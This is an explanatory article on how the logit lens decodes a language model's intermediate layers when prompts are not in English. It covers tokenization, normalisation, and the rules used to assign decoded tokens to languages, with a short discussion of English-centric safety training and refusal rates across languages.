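# Reading a language model's next-token predictions with the logit lens when the prompt is not in English

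## How a multilingual language model arrives at its next token

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability that each token, or unit of text, in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Chat assistants write their answers by repeating this computation. Each computation passes through dozens of stages, and since 2020 researchers have had a simple technique, the logit lens, for reading a provisional next word at each stage. When the prompt and the expected answer are both in Chinese, the provisional words are often English, and sometimes they are words of refusal, such as "Sorry". Interpreting these readings requires some knowledge of the ordinary computation, which can be followed with one short prompt.

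In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) prompted Meta's Llama-2 models with a short list of French words and their Chinese translations, leaving out the last translation. The prompt ended with `Français: "fleur" - 中文: "`. 中文 means "Chinese" and "fleur" is French for "flower", so the correct continuation is 花, the Chinese word for "flower".

### Tokens and the vocabulary

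Before the network processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters, and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, which the model uses for both input and output in every language it handles. Both "flower" and 花 have entries, and neither entry is labeled by language.

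Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model. The usual procedure, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the intended size. Strings that are frequent in the sample therefore tend to become single tokens. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used the merges in the first LLaMA model's tokenizer, which Llama-2 reuses, to infer what text was in its sample. Code and some twenty European languages in Latin or Cyrillic script made up 95.7% of the inferred sample, while Chinese, Arabic and Hindi made up 0.0%. Even so, Wendler and colleagues found 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in the vocabulary and have a single-token English translation.

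When a character has no token of its own, the tokenizer falls back on bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. Vocabularies include 256 byte tokens, one for each possible value, so no information is lost. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, a basic Latin letter takes one byte and characters of other scripts take several, as *Between words and characters* (2021) points out. For example, 花 takes three, written in hexadecimal as E8, 8A and B1. A byte token means very little alone, because E8 is the first byte of about four thousand different Chinese characters.

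Llama-2's tokenizer splits words into many more tokens in some languages than in others. Pramod (2026), in *Efficiency Measured in English*, tested a smaller model with the same tokenizer, TinyLlama, on matching sentences in eleven Indic languages and in Latin script. A word in Latin script took 1.34 tokens on average, while a word of Kannada, a language of southern India, took 22.60. For Odia, whose script has no entries in the vocabulary, 93.6% of the tokens were raw bytes. Words in other European languages are split less than these, but more than English words. Among the words that Wendler and colleagues selected for their tests, 55% of the French ones were single tokens, as were 43% of the German, 13% of the Russian, and one of the 99 Estonian. A technique that displays one token at a time can therefore often show an English word whole, but will usually show only a fragment of its Russian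 counterpart.

Larger vocabularies have since closed much of this gap, though unevenly. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted the byte tokens that Qwen3.8's tokenizer produces when it splits a character into pieces. Qwen3.8 is a recent Chinese model with a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. Byte tokens made up 0.003% of all tokens in Russian web text, 0.44% in Chinese, 1.3% in Korean and 45% in Amharic. The share depends on the vocabulary rather than the language itself. In the same Arabic sample, byte tokens made up 0.21% of all tokens under Qwen's tokenizer and 22.5% under that of MiniCPM5-2B, whose vocabulary is about half the size.

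### Layers and the residual stream

Each token number picks out a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. In the smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, the list is 4,096 numbers long; in the largest, with 70 billion, it is 8,192. The prompt has now become a row of vectors, one for each token position, and this row passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. A layer computes an update for every position and adds it to the vector already there. The vector that a position holds after a given layer is its hidden state. With $h_i^{(j)}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ for the computation inside that layer, Wendler and colleagues write the step as

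$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

The list in the brackets stops at position $i$ because a position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. Inside the layer, a component called attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In the flower prompt, the last token is the opening quotation mark. Its starting vector contains nothing about flowers or Chinese, so attention has to bring in that information from "fleur", 中文 and the worked examples further up.

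Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the hidden state after the last layer equals the starting vector plus all the updates. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Information that an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite. The vectors also have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so an operation designed for the last hidden state will at least run on any other.

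### From the last hidden state to probabilities

Normalisation comes first. Llama-2 divides the last hidden state by the root mean square of its entries, which brings every vector to a standard size, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary: 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers in the smallest model, or about 131 million numbers. This gives every token a raw score, its logit. For a token $t$ with row $u_t$, at the last position $n$ and after the last layer $m$,

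$$z_t = u_t \cdot \mathrm{norm}\left(h_n^{(m)}\right)$$

The dot is the scalar product, so the logit of 花 is high when the normalised hidden state points in roughly the direction of the row for 花. "flower" has a row of its own, and the two tokens compete like any others. A function called softmax finally turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The outcome is the next-token distribution, 32,000 probabilities that add up to 1.

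In an invented example, the vocabulary has only three tokens, and 花 has a logit of 9, "flower" 7 and "chair" 4. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. Adding 100 to all three logits would change nothing, since only the differences matter, and a lead of 2 always means a probability about 7.4 times as high. No token's probability is ever exactly zero. A token's rank and its probability are separate pieces of information, because when the distribution is nearly flat over 32,000 tokens, the top-ranked token may have a probability of a small fraction of one percent.

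To write a longer text, a program takes a token from the distribution (the most probable one, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. The model computes a next-token distribution at every position of the prompt, but the program uses only the one at the last position to choose the new token. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (*PatchLens*, 2026) held a workshop on these methods for thirteen philosophy graduate students, and one of the points that confused the students was that the model makes a prediction at every position.

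### How much of the training text is English

Training sets all the learned numbers mentioned so far. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest phase, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting model reflects the text it had to predict, which for most models was largely English.

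Llama-2 is an old model, but it remains the standard example because Meta published the language breakdown of its training data. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, ran a language detector over the pretraining corpus and classed 89.70% of the documents as English. Another 8.38% had no identifiable language, partly because some were program code. German, the largest of the other languages, made up 0.17%, and Chinese made up 0.13%. If the percentages for documents also hold for tokens, 0.13% of Llama-2's two trillion training tokens is 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese, which is why Wendler and colleagues consider the model multilingual despite its bias toward English.

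Outsiders mostly have to estimate how much of each language is in a newer model's training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) records that Meta described Llama 3.1's training data only as a broad mix with 8% multilingual text and gave no shares for single languages. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) tried to estimate such shares by having models generate 100,000 texts each from an empty prompt and counting the languages, assuming that a model's unprompted output resembles its training data. For comparison, they sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use.

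| | English | Chinese | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | sample of documents |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | published by Meta |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 2.6% | estimate from generated text |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 3.1% | estimate from generated text |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 22.8% | estimate from generated text |

The estimates deserve some caution. Takase and Honda checked their method on Llama 2, where the true shares are known, and obtained rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes. This means the method puts the languages in about the right order, but the percentages could still be wrong. However, the estimate for Llama 3.1 leaves 7.7% for all languages other than English, which is close to Meta's own figure of 8%. English seems to make up a far larger share of these models' training data than of the web, including for the model from a Chinese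 company.

### Safety training and refusals

A model fresh from pretraining continues any text, harmful or not, so developers add safety training to make it decline dangerous requests. For the chat version of Llama-2, Meta's annotators first wrote provocative prompts and safe replies for the model to imitate. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compared several replies and picked the safest, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its scores guided further training. Finally, the developers put an instruction to be safe and responsible before the prompt, collected the model's answers, and trained it to give the same answers without the instruction. The resulting model produces refusals, and one published sample opens with "I'm sorry, but I cannot comply with that request." The model generates a refusal token by token, like any other text,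 so the next-token distribution at the end of the prompt already shows whether such an opening is likely.

Safety training relies on English even more than pretraining does. Meta's annotators wrote some attack prompts in other languages, but Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that testing up to the release had been in English. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) describe existing safety datasets as still heavily English-centric. They explain that native speakers willing to do this work are expensive and slow to recruit, and that the language models that could translate harmful prompts tend to refuse.

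What a model learns about refusing in English carries over only partly to other languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the same kinds of harmful requests in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text, 78.9% in the middle group, and 43.9% in the lowest group, which includes Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. They rarely refused harmless requests, even in the lowest group (9.8%), so they had not simply stopped giving usable answers there. Chinese is in the top group, so we should expect refusals to fail less often on Chinese prompts than on prompts in languages with less text.

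Not every model is less safe in other languages than in English. Neuwinger and colleagues translated a standard set of harmful prompts into dozens of languages and tested larger and more recent open models. Olmo-3.1 gave no unsafe answers to the English originals and 13.7% to the translations. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS stayed at or below 0.5% on both, while Llama-3.3 gave more unsafe answers in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). For the models that are less safe in other languages, *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, suggests that training dominated by English ties refusal to English token sequences, so a prompt in another language may not trigger it.

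Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to prompts written entirely in Chinese, including descriptions with a gap for the missing word. In the middle layers, the English translation of the answer typically had a higher probability than the Chinese word, which overtook it only towards the end, even though the prompt neither contained English nor asked for it. If the lens shows "flower" in layer 20, the model may be translating into English and back, or the English row of the unembedding matrix may only be the closest to a hidden state that belongs to no particular language. The same uncertainty affects how we read refusals. If a Chinese prompt asks for something harmful, a refusal would have to begin with a Chinese word such as 抱歉, and it is unclear whether "Sorry" in the middle layers means that a refusal is coming.

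## How the logit lens turns an intermediate state into token probabilities

The logit lens applies a model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the hidden state after an earlier layer, such as layer 20, to give every token in the vocabulary a probability. It requires access to the model's weights but no training or extra data.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the hidden state $h$ at one token position after one layer.
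2. Apply the model's final normalisation to $h$.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get the logits.
4. Apply softmax to get the probabilities.
5. Record the top-ranked tokens, the rank and probability of any token of interest, and the entropy of the distribution.
6. Repeat for the other layers.

Steps 2 to 4 fit into one formula:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h)\right)$$

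*An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025) gives one expression for the logits at the last layer and another for those at earlier layers. The two differ only in which hidden state they use, so at the last layer the lens reproduces the model's real output.

Entropy measures how widely the distribution spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

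The entropy of the token probabilities is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and about 15 bits when 32,000 tokens share it equally. When entropy is high, the top-ranked token may lead by very little.

The procedure works at any token position, but to study the answer to the flower prompt we need the last position. Researchers usually display the results as a grid of positions and layers. Lincroft and colleagues describe each cell as containing the most probable token, with a colour that gives its probability, its rank or the entropy.

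Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, call the numbers at an intermediate layer "pseudo-logits". They show what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Those layers do add something, and the prediction can change completely. In a workshop held by Lincroft and colleagues, one student gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the top token at the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

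For each answer, it helps to record both the first layer where the correct token ranks highest and the layer from which it stays highest. Kongmanee did this for GPT-2 on questions about several documents. The gap between the two layers was larger on average when the document with the answer was in the middle of the prompt than when it was at either end.

### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose a model has hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. After some middle layer, the normalised state is (2, 1). The unembedding matrix's row for "flower" is (1.5, 0.5), so the token's logit is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. At a later layer, the normalised state is (1, 2), so the logit for "flower" is 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5.

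| Token | Row in $W_U$ | Logit for (2, 1) | Probability | Logit for (1, 2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 69% | 2.5 | 26% |
| 花 | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 25% | 3.5 | 71% |
| fleur | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 6% | 0.5 | 4% |

The English word leads at the earlier layer and the Chinese word at the later one, the pattern Wendler and colleagues found in Llama-2. Yet no step in this example translates anything. The logit of "flower" minus the logit of 花 is the first number of the state minus the second, so "flower" leads whenever the first number is larger. Between the two layers the state changed by (−1, 1), which reversed the order. The lens displays an English word at the earlier layer because it always ranks vocabulary tokens, whatever the state represents.

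We can also multiply the change itself by the unembedding matrix. For (−1, 1) this gives −1 for "flower", +1 for 花 and −0.5 for "fleur", which are the differences between the two logit columns. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direct logit attribution and distinguishes it from the logit lens. The lens decodes the running total in the residual stream, not just what a single layer or attention head has added to it. In a real model the contributions add up only if we keep the scale of the normalisation fixed.

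A token's logit depends on the length of its row as well as its direction, so the top-ranked token is not necessarily the one "closest" to the hidden state, though people often describe it that way. The normalised state (2.24, 0) points exactly in the direction of the French token "fleur", but "flower" gets a logit of about 3.4 and "fleur" only 1.1, because the row for "flower" is much longer.

### What changes without the normalisation

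Many papers shorten the formula to $W_U h$, including the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *LLM Microscope* (2025). Implementing this short version literally gives different results from the full formula.

If the hidden state in the example is (0.2, 0.1) before normalisation, it has the same direction as (2, 1) but a tenth of the length. Multiplying it directly by the matrix gives logits of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.1, which become probabilities of 37%, 34% and 29%. A hidden state of (20, 10) would give "flower" more than 99.9%. The tokens rank in the same order in both cases, but the prediction looks uncertain at the first layer and certain at the second only because the vectors differ in length. Without normalisation, a plot of probability or entropy across layers would therefore partly reflect the lengths of the hidden states.

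Normalisation can also change the order of the tokens, because it multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If the weights tripled the second number and left the first alone, (2, 1) would become (2, 3), and 花 would score 5.5 to 4.5 for "flower". GPT-2's older kind of normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries, which can reorder the tokens as well. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, therefore normalises every state that has not already passed through a normalisation layer. It also reads the residual stream at two points in each layer, before attention and before the feed-forward network, so the same layer number in two papers may refer to slightly different states.

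### The 2020 post on GPT-2

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist named the technique in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier Google model, had described essentially the same method a few months before. The post examines the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end. Since the vectors at both ends can be interpreted as tokens, nostalgebraist asked whether those in between can be too.

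The test text was part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. The top-ranked tokens were often nonsense in the earliest layers. They then became words of the right part of speech or style, and later better candidates, although some of these phases were missing at some positions. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" in one intermediate layer and the correct "oregressive" in later layers. After "model with 175", the top token was first "million" and then a comma, and the correct "billion" never ranked first.

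The top token shows only part of each layer's distribution, so *interpreting GPT* also tracks two other quantities. One is the rank of the model's final top token at each layer. In most cases this rank had improved greatly by the middle layers, even where another token was still on top. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. After the first layer, the divergence from the final distribution shrank fairly smoothly, and it was often small well before the last layer. From these results, nostalgebraist interpreted the layers as successive guesses, in which the model has a rough prediction by the middle layers and refines it in the later ones.

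At first, nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once, because after one layer the distribution already resembled the final output more than the input token. Two readers suggested measuring the divergence from the input instead. The jump after the first layer then looked far smaller, and many input tokens still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,257. The hidden states were the same in both plots, so the break seemed sudden largely because of the choice of comparison.

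### Why the method can work, and why early layers often decode to noise

A language model's intermediate states don't have to make sense as tokens. Nostalgebraist gives the example of a model that computes the same outputs as GPT-2 but rotates the vector at every layer. The rotation would lose no information, but the lens would fail. In our small example, a quarter turn changes (2, 1) into (−1, 2), and the lens then gives 花 a probability of 91% instead of 25%.

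*interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why such rotations mostly don't occur in real models. The first is the residual stream: since layers only add to the vector, a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. The second is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason rules out rotations entirely. In a later update to the post, nostalgebraist reported that a variant of the lens helped "dramatically" with some other models, so the plain version evidently does not work equally well on every model.

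The logit lens works worst in the early layers. Training adjusts the unembedding matrix to decode the last hidden state, but it doesn't push the state after layer 3 to be decodable in the same way. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in four open models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2. They cut off paragraphs from the English Wikipedia at random points, recorded the top-ranked token at every layer, and sorted these tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia. With the logit lens, most of the top-ranked tokens in early layers came from outside the 1,000 most common. A nearly random choice would give the same result, since 98% of GPT-2's vocabulary lies outside those 1,000.

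When Gupta and colleagues read the early layers with the tuned lens, which first transforms the hidden state, they found the opposite. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens after the first layer were among the ten most common, such as "the", compared with about a third at the last layer. To check whether the tuned lens had just learned to favour common words, they retrained it so that "the" counted for only a thousandth as much, but "the" remained one of the most frequent top tokens in the early layers. They conclude that early hidden states contain information about which words are common, and that the logit lens does not decode it.

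Even with the better readout, about 80% of the common words that ranked first after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B had been replaced by another token by the final layer. An isolated English or Chinese word in the first few layers is therefore poor evidence of anything, with either lens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers. It treats the tokens as a sign of what can be decoded and does not claim that they cause the output. Restricting the layers is a sensible precaution, although the cut-off depends partly on where the output looked readable in examples.

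### Intermediate layers and the last layer

Some papers also use "logit lens" to mean inspecting the top-ranked tokens at the last layer. In *English as Defense Proxy*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave a model a harmful request in English with an instruction to answer in Chinese, and found "Sorry" and "Unable" among the highest-scoring next tokens. They call this a logit lens analysis, but their table lists a next-token distribution with no layer specified, so it appears to show the model's actual output.

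If "Sorry" has a probability of 2% at the last layer, a program that samples from the distribution will begin about 2% of its answers with "Sorry". A probability of 2% after layer 20 doesn't predict how often answers will begin that way, because later layers may raise it to 90% or reduce it to almost nothing. "Flower" could be the most probable token for many layers and have almost no probability at the end, so the last layer's distribution doesn't show what the model computed earlier.

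Reading an intermediate layer requires access to the model's internal states, so in practice only the developer's staff can do it unless the model is open. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that the interfaces of many leading commercial models reveal the top 20 logits of the last layer, so outsiders can often inspect those without that access.

### What the lens leaves out

The lens doesn't show how a layer computed its hidden state. In particular, it omits the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from each earlier one. In another test in *interpreting GPT*, the prompt contains the words "when people say" twice, and the first time "plasma" follows. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the token reached the top only in the very last layers. The grid of tokens doesn't show how the model detected the repetition or which position it copied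 from. Kongmanee adds that middle layers may refine features or reweight the context without moving any particular token up the ranking.

Some of the content of the hidden state itself is also missing from the readout. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and for two tokens $t$ and $s$ with rows $u_t$ and $u_s$ the difference is

$$z_t - z_s = (u_t - u_s) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h)$$

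Any part of the normalised state that is perpendicular to all such row differences has no effect on the probabilities. Suppose the states in our example had a third number, and every token's row had the same entry in the third place. The third number would then raise or lower all the logits equally, so the lens would still give "flower" 69%, even though that number could encode whether a request is harmful.

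It is uncertain how much content real models can hold that is completely invisible in this way. Replying to comments on the post, nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-2 has dimensions that hardly affect the vocabulary, since it has to fit 50,257 tokens into 1,600 dimensions. But a researcher can also miss content that is not completely invisible, because a small effect spread over thousands of tokens will not show up in a list of the top ten.

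Experiments by Fedzechkina and colleagues support this second point. They showed pictures of simple objects to three models that process both images and text, and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the hidden states, recovered almost everything about the scene, including the colours of objects that the question did not mention. The two highest logits at the last layer, those for "Yes" and "No", contained mostly information that affected the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. Including more logits made more of the other details recoverable. The experiments did not apply the plain lens to intermediate layers, but they suggest that much of the information loss comes from reading only the highest-ranked tokens.

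The logit lens does not test what later layers do with the information it displays. Barez and colleagues therefore describe it as correlational, because a decoded token is at most something one can recover from the state, and the model may never use it. A state's top token can also differ from the state's effect on the output. When Lincroft and colleagues applied the lens to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, it ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the state at "Tower" after layer 20. They then copied this state into a run on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

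## How decoded tokens are assigned to a language

The logit lens gives probabilities for tokens, so any claim that a layer is "60% English" depends on a rule that turns those probabilities into language scores. Many tokens belong to more than one language. For example, "an" is an English article, the French word for "year" and a German preposition. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, call the inferred language the latent language and stress that nobody can observe it directly. Since there is no true value to compare a score with, we have to judge each rule by the errors it can make.

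### The first token of a known answer

Wendler and colleagues avoid much of the ambiguity by using prompts with only one sensible answer. In the flower prompt, a Chinese answer has to be 花 and an English one "flower", so they only need the probabilities of these two words. A word can start with different tokens, however, so they add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it:

$$P(\ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \mathrm{Start}(w_\ell)} P(t)$$

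Here $w_\ell$ is the answer in language $\ell$, and $\mathrm{Start}(w_\ell)$ is the set of tokens that can begin it. For "flower", the set contains "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", plus the versions with a leading space, which are separate tokens in the vocabulary. For 花, it contains the character's own token and the byte token E8, the first of its three bytes.

The table applies the rule to an invented lens distribution. It adds French as a third language and leaves out the versions with a leading space.

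| Token | Probability | English "flower" | French "fleur" | Chinese 花 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 18% | 18% | | |
| flow | 2% | 2% | | |
| fl | 6% | 6% | 6% | |
| f | 4% | 4% | 4% | |
| fleur | 3% | | 3% | |
| 花 | 5% | | | 5% |
| byte E8 | 1% | | | 1% |
| Total | 39% | 30% | 13% | 6% |

The three language scores add up to 49%, although the tokens' combined probability is only 39%. The rule counts "f" and "fl" twice because they begin both "flower" and "fleur". Without these two tokens, English drops to 20% and French to 3%, so most of the French score came from tokens that fit English equally well.

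To prevent this, Wendler and colleagues discard words that share their first token with the English translation, such as "photographier", which starts with "photo" just as "photograph" does. Taken literally, this filter also excludes "fleur" as a French answer. It leaves only 56 French words for the main tests, and these are not typical of French, because so many French words resemble their English translations.

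Filtering against English doesn't help distinguish Chinese from Japanese. 花 is also the Japanese word for "flower" and uses the same token, so if Japanese were a fourth candidate in the table, it would get the same 6% as Chinese. The byte token is even less specific, since it begins thousands of characters that both languages use.

Even within one language, the first token may not identify the word. The first token of "flower" could be "flow", which is also a word, or "f", which also begins "for" and "from". This problem is worse in languages where most words take several tokens. The Russian word for "flower" is цветок, so a token for цвет would count towards it, but цвет alone means "colour". A Russian score can be too high because it includes the beginnings of other words. It can also be too low, because a hidden state that represents a flower may match the single token "flower" but no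 single Russian token. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization may be why English was less prominent when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, since all their Chinese words were single tokens.

### Synonyms and thresholds

Scoring just one translation also misses some correct answers. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) therefore add up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages. Aya-23 is a model that Cohere trained on 23 languages. Longer word lists make accidental matches more likely, so the researchers use a dataset with little token overlap between languages and ignore probabilities below 0.1.

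The effect of a 10% threshold depends on whether we apply it to single tokens or to each language's total. Suppose three Spanish synonyms have a probability of 5% each and one English word has 12%. If the threshold applies to single tokens, Spanish gets 0% and English 12%. If it applies to the totals, Spanish gets 15% and English 12%. In both cases, a score of zero only means that every probability tested was below 10%.

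When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, Trinley and colleagues also found Japanese tokens in the middle and late layers. They attribute this to similarities between the languages, but shared characters could have contributed. Their sample prompt contains 心脏, the Chinese word for "heart", and the Japanese word, 心臓, begins with the same character. If the lens shows 心, no rule based on the first token can assign it to one language. The low overlap in the dataset reduces this problem, but repeating the analysis only with words that are written in syllabic scripts in Japanese would be a clearer test.

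### Answers of several tokens

We can also score the whole answer. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) did this for multiple-choice questions, using two model families, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. They feed the answer into the model one token at a time, use the lens to read the probability of each next token at a given layer, and multiply the results:

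$$P(w) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(w_k \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1})$$

The words "flower" and "flow" now get different scores. But every additional token multiplies the score by a number below 1, which disadvantages languages whose words are split into many tokens. Lim and colleagues therefore normalise the score for length.

This correction can go too far. Suppose "flower" is a single token with a probability of 10%, and 花 has no token of its own, so the model has to produce it as the bytes E8, 8A and B1. E8 has a probability of 1%. Once we feed it in, 8A gets 90%, and then B1 gets 95%, because few other continuations make sense. The product is about 0.9%, so English leads by more than ten to one. A common normalisation takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is about 20% for 花. This puts Chinese ahead by two to one, even though the layer gives the first byte of 花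 a probability of only 1%.

Lim and colleagues report the log ratio of the score of the answer in the prompt's language to the score of its English translation. In the largest Gemma model, the answer in the prompt's language scored higher from layer 22 on. The exact layer probably depends on the tokenizer and the length correction. Multiple-choice prompts contain the answers in the prompt's language but not in English, so the model may partly be copying.

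### Scripts and function words

All of these rules require knowing the answer in advance. For open-ended text, we can instead sort the vocabulary into groups once and add up the probabilities of the tokens in each group. A script mask covers tokens whose characters belong to one writing system in the Unicode standard. For related languages that share a script, a mask can use characters that only one of them has. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) counts such characters in a model's finished translations, for example æ and ø for Norwegian and ä and ö for Swedish. We can also use a list of function words, short grammatical words like "the", that occur only in English.

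Script masks reliably separate some pairs of languages but are useless for others. A token in Hangul, the Korean alphabet, is almost certainly Korean, but a token in Latin script could be English, French, Indonesian or program code, and one in Chinese characters could be Chinese or Japanese. Matching tokens against function words rarely picks the wrong language, but it misses "flower" and nearly every other content word.

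Suppose the logit lens assigns 50% of the probability after some layer to tokens in Latin script and 1% to English function words. Neither figure measures the total probability on English, because the first includes every language written in Latin script and the second leaves out most English words.

These scores also need a baseline, because a completely flat distribution gives each script a score equal to its share of the vocabulary. If half the tokens in the vocabulary are in Latin script, a layer with a flat distribution would score 50% for Latin script.

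### Romanised words that look English

A token in Latin script may come from a language normally written in another script. *The Latin Substrate* examines romanisation, the spelling of words from other scripts in Latin letters, in five models from the Llama and Aya families. The models had to transliterate about 130 Malayalam words, writing them in Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Cyrillic and Greek script without translating them. None of these tasks called for Latin letters in the input or the answer.

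Latin letters still appeared in the lens readings. When Llama-2-13B wrote "kaduva", the Malayalam word for "tiger", in Devanagari, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" in the middle and upper layers before the corresponding Devanagari pieces. When the model had to write the Hindi word for "rain" in Cyrillic, the lens showed "bar", a romanised piece of the Hindi word. A Latin-script mask would count all these tokens, and anyone looking for English words would probably accept "bar" too.

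*The Latin Substrate* measures how common this is with the "latent fraction", the share of generation steps at which a romanised piece appears at a given layer. The main text requires the piece to be the top-ranked token and have a probability above 0.1, but the formula in the appendix requires only the probability. If the correct Devanagari token had 80% and a romanised one 12%, the step would count under the formula but not under the main text's definition. Romanised pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five target scripts. They were more common in transliteration than an earlier study had found in translation and fill-in-the-blank tasks, so these results probably overstate the problem for prompts like the flower prompt.

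The researchers also tested whether they could change the script of the output. They calculated the average difference between hidden states for Hindi or Arabic text in its usual script and for the same text in Latin letters. Adding this difference at every layer switched the script of the answer and largely preserved its meaning. The model's attention consists of many parallel units called heads, and changing the output of a few heads in the later layers had a similar effect. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B romanised Hindi prompts and replaced the output of five heads with their output on the same text in Devanagari. All the answers switched to Devanagari when they did this at every step, and 36% switched when they did it only for the first token.

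The reverse direction was harder. The same replacement from Latin to Devanagari runs switched 77% of the answers, and no small group of heads stood out. Setting the ten most important heads to zero turned 20% of the Devanagari answers into Latin script, but no Latin answers into Devanagari. *The Latin Substrate* concludes that Latin script is something like the default for these models. The experiments support this for the output, but the default they describe is a script, and a mask can easily misclassify Latin-script tokens as English.

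### Language classifiers

A program that identifies languages can label whatever words appear. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) used one in *LinguaMap* to find the layers that control the output language. At each layer, they take the top-ranked token for every position of the model's answer and join the tokens into words. A classifier compares the characters of each word with statistical profiles and gives a probability for each language. A layer's language score is the average over these words. Using whole words avoids some of the trouble with prefixes that languages share, such as "photo", which is ambiguous until it is completed as "photographier".

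On exam questions in five languages other than English, English scored highest in the larger Qwen-3 model (32 billion parameters) until around layer 55. In Bloom-7.1B, an older multilingual model, the English score stayed below 0.1. The scores for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were between 0.4 and 1 in Bloom's first ten layers, then fell and recovered towards the end. Tamo and colleagues attribute the large variation in Bloom's scores to ambiguous decodings.

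I would be especially cautious about the early layers. The classifier receives only the top token, so a top token with 0.3% probability counts as much as one with 99%. The classifier must also divide its own probability among languages, so it assigns a language even to noise.

Joining a layer's top-ranked tokens may also produce words that don't exist, because the model computes each position from the answer it actually wrote, not from the token that layer ranked first at the previous position. If a layer ranks "flow" first at one position and "eur" first at the next, the classifier receives "floweur".

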